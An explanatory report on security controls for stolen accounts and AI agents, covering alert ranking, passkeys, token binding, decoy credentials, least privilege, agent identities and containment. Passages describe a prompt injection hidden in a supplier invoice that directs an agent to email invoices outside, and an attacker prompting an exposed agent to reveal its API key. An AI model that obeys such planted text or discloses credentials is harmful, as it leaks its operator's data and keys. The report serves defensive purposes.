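A team with a fixed number of analysts can also rank alerts instead of setting a threshold for them. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts by risk so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. They scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, how irregularly it occurred, and the number and variety of other alerts around it. Across eight datasets, a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92 per cent of the time on average,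 compared with 72 per cent when alerts were ranked by severity alone. Four of the five networks behind the data were test environments, and the attack on the fifth was simulated. Ranking is less suitable for deciding which accounts to suspend, because some account always ranks first, even when none has been compromised.

### One identity for two users

These calculations become harder if Ruth and her AI agent share an account. The technology news site ITWeb points out that an executive whose agent sends hundreds of messages a day can look exactly like a criminal who has stolen the executive's login. The article recommends a baseline that includes each person's usual AI use.

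That works if the agent's workload is steady. If it read exactly 400 invoices every day on top of Ruth's usual 40 files, her average would rise to 440 but her standard deviation would stay at 2.9. A thief who took another 300 files would still stand out.

But suppose Ruth uses the agent on only half of her working days. Her average becomes 240 files a day, and her standard deviation about 200. If the thief takes 300 files on a day when the agent is idle, the total is 340 and the z-score is only 0.5. On a day when the agent is working, the total is 740 and the z-score is 2.5, still below the 1980 prototype's limit of 2.58. Before Ruth had the agent, the same theft would have scored 103. Medians don't solve the problem, because the agent's busy days are too common to count as outliers.

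Suspending a shared account is also more disruptive, because it stops both Ruth and the agent. If the company gives the agent its own machine identity, Ruth's baseline returns to 40 files a day and the theft scores 103 again. The company can then suspend the agent while Ruth keeps working.

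## Which technical checks should stand behind a speed rule?

At Ruth's company, a thief causes about one in 112 speed alarms. The company can raise that share by checking each alarm against other evidence before anyone acts on it. It also needs to limit what an account can do, because a thief who works slowly never sets off the rule, and a fast one may finish before an analyst looks at the alarm.

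### Checking who is behind an alarm

If Ruth's account reads 400 invoices in a minute, the software can pause the session and ask her to sign in again. The new sign-in should use a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, because a thief who tricked her out of her password could also trick her out of a one-time code. With a passkey, the website keeps a public key, and Ruth's phone or laptop keeps the matching private key, which it uses only after she unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. The website sends a random number, and the device signs it together with the address of the site that asked. If Ruth is on a fake page, the signed address is wrong and the real site rejects the signature.

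A valid signature shows that someone who can unlock Ruth's device is present, but not that this person started the download. The signature proves nothing if the thief registered the device, as Storm-2949 did after removing an employee's phone. The company therefore shouldn't accept a device added in the past few days.

Binding Ruth's session token to a key on her device can stop a thief from using a copy of the token. One standard for this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which can counter many token thefts, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST. Ruth's program creates a key pair, and the service writes a fingerprint of the public key into her token. With every request, the program sends a short note, signed with the private key, containing the address it is calling, the time and a number it never reuses. A thief who has only the token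 can't sign the note, so a request with a valid note is very unlikely to come from someone using a copied token. Ruth doesn't have to do anything. But malware on her laptop may be able to use the key without copying it.

The company can also ask Ruth through a second channel, such as her phone. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), a product announcement, gives the example of an agent that finds a flight overnight, holds the fare, and sends the airline, times and total to the customer's phone for approval in the morning. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent* describes a stricter version, in which the person's device signs the terms. If the agent then changes the amount or the recipient, the signature becomes invalid.

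Ruth can answer a message that names a specific action, such as "Did you download 400 invoices at 14:02?" A generic "Approve this sign-in?" gives her nothing to judge, and NIST warns that people who see too many such requests begin to click "allow" by reflex.

If Ruth is the thief, she will pass all of these checks. Passing them is evidence that her account wasn't stolen, but it can't clear her of misusing her own access. To check for misuse, the analyst has to ask someone else, such as her manager, whether her work required the files.

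### Decoy credentials

Decoys don't depend on Ruth's identity or her pace. The security team leaves a realistic key in a vault or a configuration file, gives it no access to anything real, and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) argues that AI agents are especially likely to be caught, because they try everything within reach. Tracebit sells decoys, but the reasoning is sound for an agent that really does behave this way. If a thief tries j of N credentials at random and k of them are decoys, the chance of hitting at least one is

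1 − C(N − k, j) / C(N, j)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. With 3 decoys among 60 credentials, a thief who tries 36 hits a decoy 94 per cent of the time. One who tries two hits a decoy 10 per cent of the time, and an insider who knows which key she wants will not hit one at all. The absence of a decoy alarm is therefore weak evidence of innocence. A decoy works better as an alarm of its own than as a reason to dismiss someone else's.

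Decoys may also deter attackers. In Tracebit's own test, telling an AI attacker that there might be decoys cut its rate of full compromise from 20 per cent to 3 per cent. The company's summary doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how likely it is that the drop was due to chance. If there were 30 attempts under each condition, the attacker would have succeeded six times without the warning and once with it, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. With 100 attempts each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

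The UK's NCSC also recommends decoys, partly because they use up an agent's time and limited attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Tracebit acknowledges that a company's own agents will trip them too. The team therefore has to steer approved agents away from the decoys and label any alarms those agents still cause.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose Ruth's company sends a passkey request after every speed alarm. Assume that 95 per cent of true alarms fail this check and stay open, and that only 1 per cent of false ones do. The daily 0.9 true alarms become 0.855, and the 100 false ones become one:

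precision = 0.855 / (0.855 + 1) = 46 per cent

Before the check, precision was about 0.9 per cent. Each check multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by the share of true alarms it keeps, divided by the share of false alarms it keeps. Here that ratio is 95. The check also lowers detection slightly, from 90 per cent of thieves to 85.5 per cent.

This works only if the two checks don't fail for the same reasons. The 95 and 1 per cent rates have to hold for activity that has already set off the speed rule, which can be very different from activity in general. For example, many false speed alarms come from scripts, some of which run while their owners are asleep. If 20 of the 100 false alarms come from such scripts and nobody answers the request, all 20 stay open, along with 1 per cent of the other 80. Precision then falls from 46 per cent to about 4 per cent, below the 5.3 per cent at which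 suspending accounts becomes worthwhile.

The opposite failure, dismissing a true alarm, is more dangerous. Suppose malware on Ruth's own laptop copies the invoices through her open session. The requests come from her usual address, and the laptop signs them with the right key. When the passkey request appears, Ruth is at her desk, assumes her session has expired and touches the fingerprint reader, so the software dismisses the alarm. The address, session key and passkey checks all fail because each tests whether Ruth's device is in use, and the thief is using it. A hijacked AI agent running on her laptop under her account creates the same problem.

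If half of all thieves work this way, the check keeps only 0.43 true alarms a day. Precision falls to 30 per cent, which still looks good, but the company now catches 43 per cent of thieves instead of 90 per cent. The table shows the daily cost, using the earlier estimates for thefts, analysts and wrongful suspensions.

| What the company does with a speed alarm | No thief uses the victim's device | Half of them do |
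|---|---|---|
| An analyst checks every alarm | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Suspend the account if the check fails, otherwise drop the alarm | £5,610 | £13,305 |
| Suspend the account if the check fails, otherwise send the alarm to an analyst | £6,150 | £9,570 |

Dropping every alarm that passes the check is the cheapest policy if the checks are independent, but the most expensive if they aren't. Sending those alarms to an analyst instead costs £540 a day more in the first case and saves over £3,700 a day in the second. A company that doesn't know how often its checks fail together should pay for the analyst.

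It can also choose a check that relies on different equipment. A message to Ruth's phone that names the 400 invoices would expose the malware on her laptop, if she reads it.

### Limits that work without an alarm

Under the principle of least privilege, an account can access only what its work requires. If Ruth needs 3,000 of the archive's 30,000 files for her job and her account can open only those, a thief using it can take at most 3,000 files, however quickly or slowly he works.

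This matters more for agents, because NIST expects them to try several routes to a goal and to use data or tools that nobody anticipated. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks (*Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026). They also recommend introducing agents gradually (Digital Watch, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*). An agent that reads invoices containing suppliers' bank details arguably already exceeds these limits.

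OAuth is a standard that lets an employee connect an outside application to their account without giving it their password, usually by clicking "allow". These permissions tend to accumulate when employees can grant them themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends that only authorised administrators grant them, and that organisations review all of them at least every six months, revoke unused ones and log how applications use their tokens.

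A company can also limit when permissions are active. Microsoft (2026) released a preview of a feature that can make an application's powerful roles temporary. If an application holds such a role for two hours a week, someone who steals its access at a random moment has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the role active, unless they can activate it themselves.

Short-lived credentials apply the same idea to keys and tokens. An attacker stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, the attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent, prompted the agent to reveal its key for accessing an AI model and used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the credits at about $600,000, or roughly $1,200 an hour. A key that expired every hour would have stopped working within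 the hour, but the attacker could have returned to the dashboard and asked for the new one. A daily spending cap would have limited the loss whether or not the key expired.

Hourly expiry is also unlikely to stop the five-minute theft from a key vault once the agent has a working credential, because a credential stolen at a random point in its hour has only a one in 12 chance of expiring within five minutes. But that agent found its credential in public code, and an hourly one would probably have expired before anyone found it there.

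Leaked secrets often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets leaked on GitHub that were valid in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026, Help Net Security reports. If owners revoked them at a steady pace, they revoked about 1 per cent a month. Deleting a secret from the current version of the code doesn't help, because the project's history still contains it. Owners have to cancel the secret itself, but they should first find out which programs depend on it, because cancelling it can stop a working service. They should then look for new keys or accounts that an intruder may have created while the secret was valid.

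The storage service should also enforce some speed limits itself instead of only raising an alarm. Suppose it refuses to send any account more than 1,000 files in ten minutes. Ruth can still download her 400 invoices, but a script that would otherwise copy 6,400 files during a 16-minute response gets at most 2,000. For a larger legitimate job, the service can slow the transfer instead of cancelling it. If the limit covers the whole account, as the NCSC advises, a thief can't get more files by opening more sessions.

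### Actions that nobody can undo

A limit on the number of requests doesn't help when a single request does the damage, such as making a large payment or deleting a database. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, recommends a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible, and a way to undo the result. It recommends checking every consequential request against such limits, because a service often can't tell whether a person or an agent is clicking.

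Confirmation works only if people are rarely asked for it. NIST describes approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce interruptions. Ruth could approve a plan to pay 30 named suppliers up to a set total, and the payments system would prompt her again only if the agent departed from the plan.

If an action can be reversed, the service doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to allow it. Microsoft's preview of "hard deletion protection" keeps critical objects in its identity service recoverable for seven days after deletion. An attacker with an administrator's session can still cause an interruption, but the company has a week to notice. Stolen data can't be recalled, so the service has to decide whether to release a file before sending it.

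Eurasia Review argues that the system holding the data should decide whether to allow each request. In its hypothetical case, a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise engineering drawings that belong to a Japanese customer. The vendor's account legitimately reads thousands of files overnight, then requests one drawing that belongs to someone else. A speed rule would flag the bulk reading but miss the improper request. A file service that checks requests against the limits of the assignment would allow the bulk work and refuse the single drawing, without having to establish whether the vendor made a mistake, lost its password or was running an agent.

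Someone has to write down the assignment in a form the service can enforce, which is difficult. Permissions by folder are easy to specify, but the list of "the invoices Ruth needs for this audit" changes every week. Eurasia Review suggests a test with harmless records, some inside a supplier's assignment and some outside it. The customer checks that the work gets done and that the service refuses every request outside the assignment before it discloses anything.

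### An identity for each agent

These limits are hard to apply to an agent that signs in as Ruth, because the agent also gets every permission she needs. NIST wants companies to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates them. The log can then record that Ruth's agent read a file on her behalf, and the detection engine can keep a separate baseline for the agent. If the agent behaves oddly, the analyst can ask its named owner about it.

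Microsoft's Entra Agent ID was the most developed scheme of this kind inside companies in late 2026, but only parts of it were finished. *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026) lists the basic platform as generally available. Access policies for agents required additional licences. Detection of risky agents was still in preview, as were the policies that manage an agent's lifecycle. Microsoft didn't recommend the lifecycle policies for live systems, so companies had to confirm by hand that each agent still had a responsible owner. Adoption may still rise, because Microsoft's Copilot Studio gives every new agent an Entra Agent ID with no way to opt out (KBY Technologies, *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, 2026).

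In Entra, agents with separate identities can share credentials. A company creates agents from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials for every agent made from it. If Ruth's invoice agent and the payroll agent share a blueprint, a thief who steals its credential can act as either, so agents that handle different kinds of sensitive data need different blueprints.

Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an AWS preview feature that distinguishes between agents working under the same role and attributes each logged action to one of them.

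Websites outside the company need to recognise agents they have never dealt with. Web Bot Auth uses signed requests so that a site doesn't have to take the sender's word for who it is (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address and includes that address in each request. The agent signs at least the name of the site it is contacting or the full address of the page. The site then fetches the keys and checks the signature.

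In October 2026, attackers made 414,210 visits to a marketplace under the name of a well-known consumer agent. If the real agent had signed its requests, the marketplace could have rejected all of those visits for lacking a valid signature. But attackers don't have to use a known name. They can also pose as an ordinary browser or publish keys at a new address.

Meunier and Major (2026) state these limits in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the message, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who intercepts a signed message can also resend it until it expires. The document, dated 1 September 2026, is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and isn't yet a standard.

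A signature also identifies the agent's operator but not the customer. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* gives the example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, and the other three lose their service. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed a framework for linking agents to the people they act for. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one tool for this, a "Hashed User ID", which is a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

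NIST's contribution is at an early stage. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that NIST's February 2026 concept paper proposed a demonstration with commercial products, which should lead to a practical guide.

### When the agent is genuine

Suppose Ruth's agent has its own identity, signs every request and is allowed to read invoices and send email. A supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the last 50 invoices to an outside address. If the agent follows them, every signature is valid, both actions are within its permissions, and 50 invoices is a normal number for it. No identity check can detect the attack, because the requests do come from Ruth's agent.

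The company can limit the damage by restricting combinations of permissions. It could let the agent send email only to addresses the company already deals with, or have it prepare drafts that Ruth sends herself. Either rule would block this attack, but neither would stop an instruction to change the bank details in a draft that Ruth approves without reading closely.

An agent can also do harm by following an honest but careless instruction. If Ruth asks it to "clear out the old invoices", it may delete records that the company has to keep by law. There is no intruder to detect, so only the limits on the agent's permission to delete, the confirmation step and the recovery period can help.

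Many agents still have no identity of their own. NIST notes that people often install agents on their own computers and let them use the local account for convenience. It suggests running such an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access to only a few files and commands.

### Friction, cost and provoked lockouts

Extra checks interrupt people far less if they follow an alarm than if they apply to every download. At about 101 alarms a day among 10,000 accounts, the average person sees one passkey request every 99 days. If each request takes 15 seconds, the whole company spends 25 minutes a day on them, compared with the 17 hours that analysts would need to examine the same alarms. However, people whose work involves scripts might see a request every morning. They need a separate machine identity for the script rather than more requests.

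A badly designed policy can lock out people who have lost a phone or can't use a fingerprint reader. Microsoft's new tool for recommending phishing-resistant sign-in starts each policy in report-only mode, so administrators can see whom it would have blocked. The tool also exempts emergency accounts, which the company needs if the normal sign-in fails. Those accounts need other strong protection, because an attacker would look for them.

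Decoys and narrower permissions mainly take staff time, while access policies for agents may require new licences, and replacing old keys can mean rewriting the programs that use them. The basics should come before any new purchase, because, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers' use of AI leaves organisations that neglect them less room for error. A company with little money should probably begin by cancelling leaked keys and removing unused permissions.

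Attackers can also trigger automatic containment deliberately to disrupt the company. An attacker could lock out a user by guessing passwords, or plant text that leads Ruth's agent to try a decoy key, so that the software suspends the agent on the day it pays suppliers. Some of Tracebit's decoys contain text designed to trigger an AI model's safety rules and make it stop. An attacker might put similar text in an invoice to halt the company's agents.

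The response should therefore be as narrow as the evidence allows. Ending one session instead of disabling the account, or blocking exports instead of all work, does less damage. The software can also base suspensions only on what an account does after signing in, and ignore failed sign-ins. An outsider without a session then can't directly trigger a suspension. An outsider who has stolen a session still can, but the company wants that session ended anyway.

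A cap on automatic suspensions protects against a mass lockout, but attackers can exploit it. If the software may suspend only ten accounts an hour, an attacker who gets ten innocent accounts suspended can use an eleventh for up to an hour without the software suspending it. When the software reaches the cap, it should call a person immediately and keep the hard limits on the archive in force.
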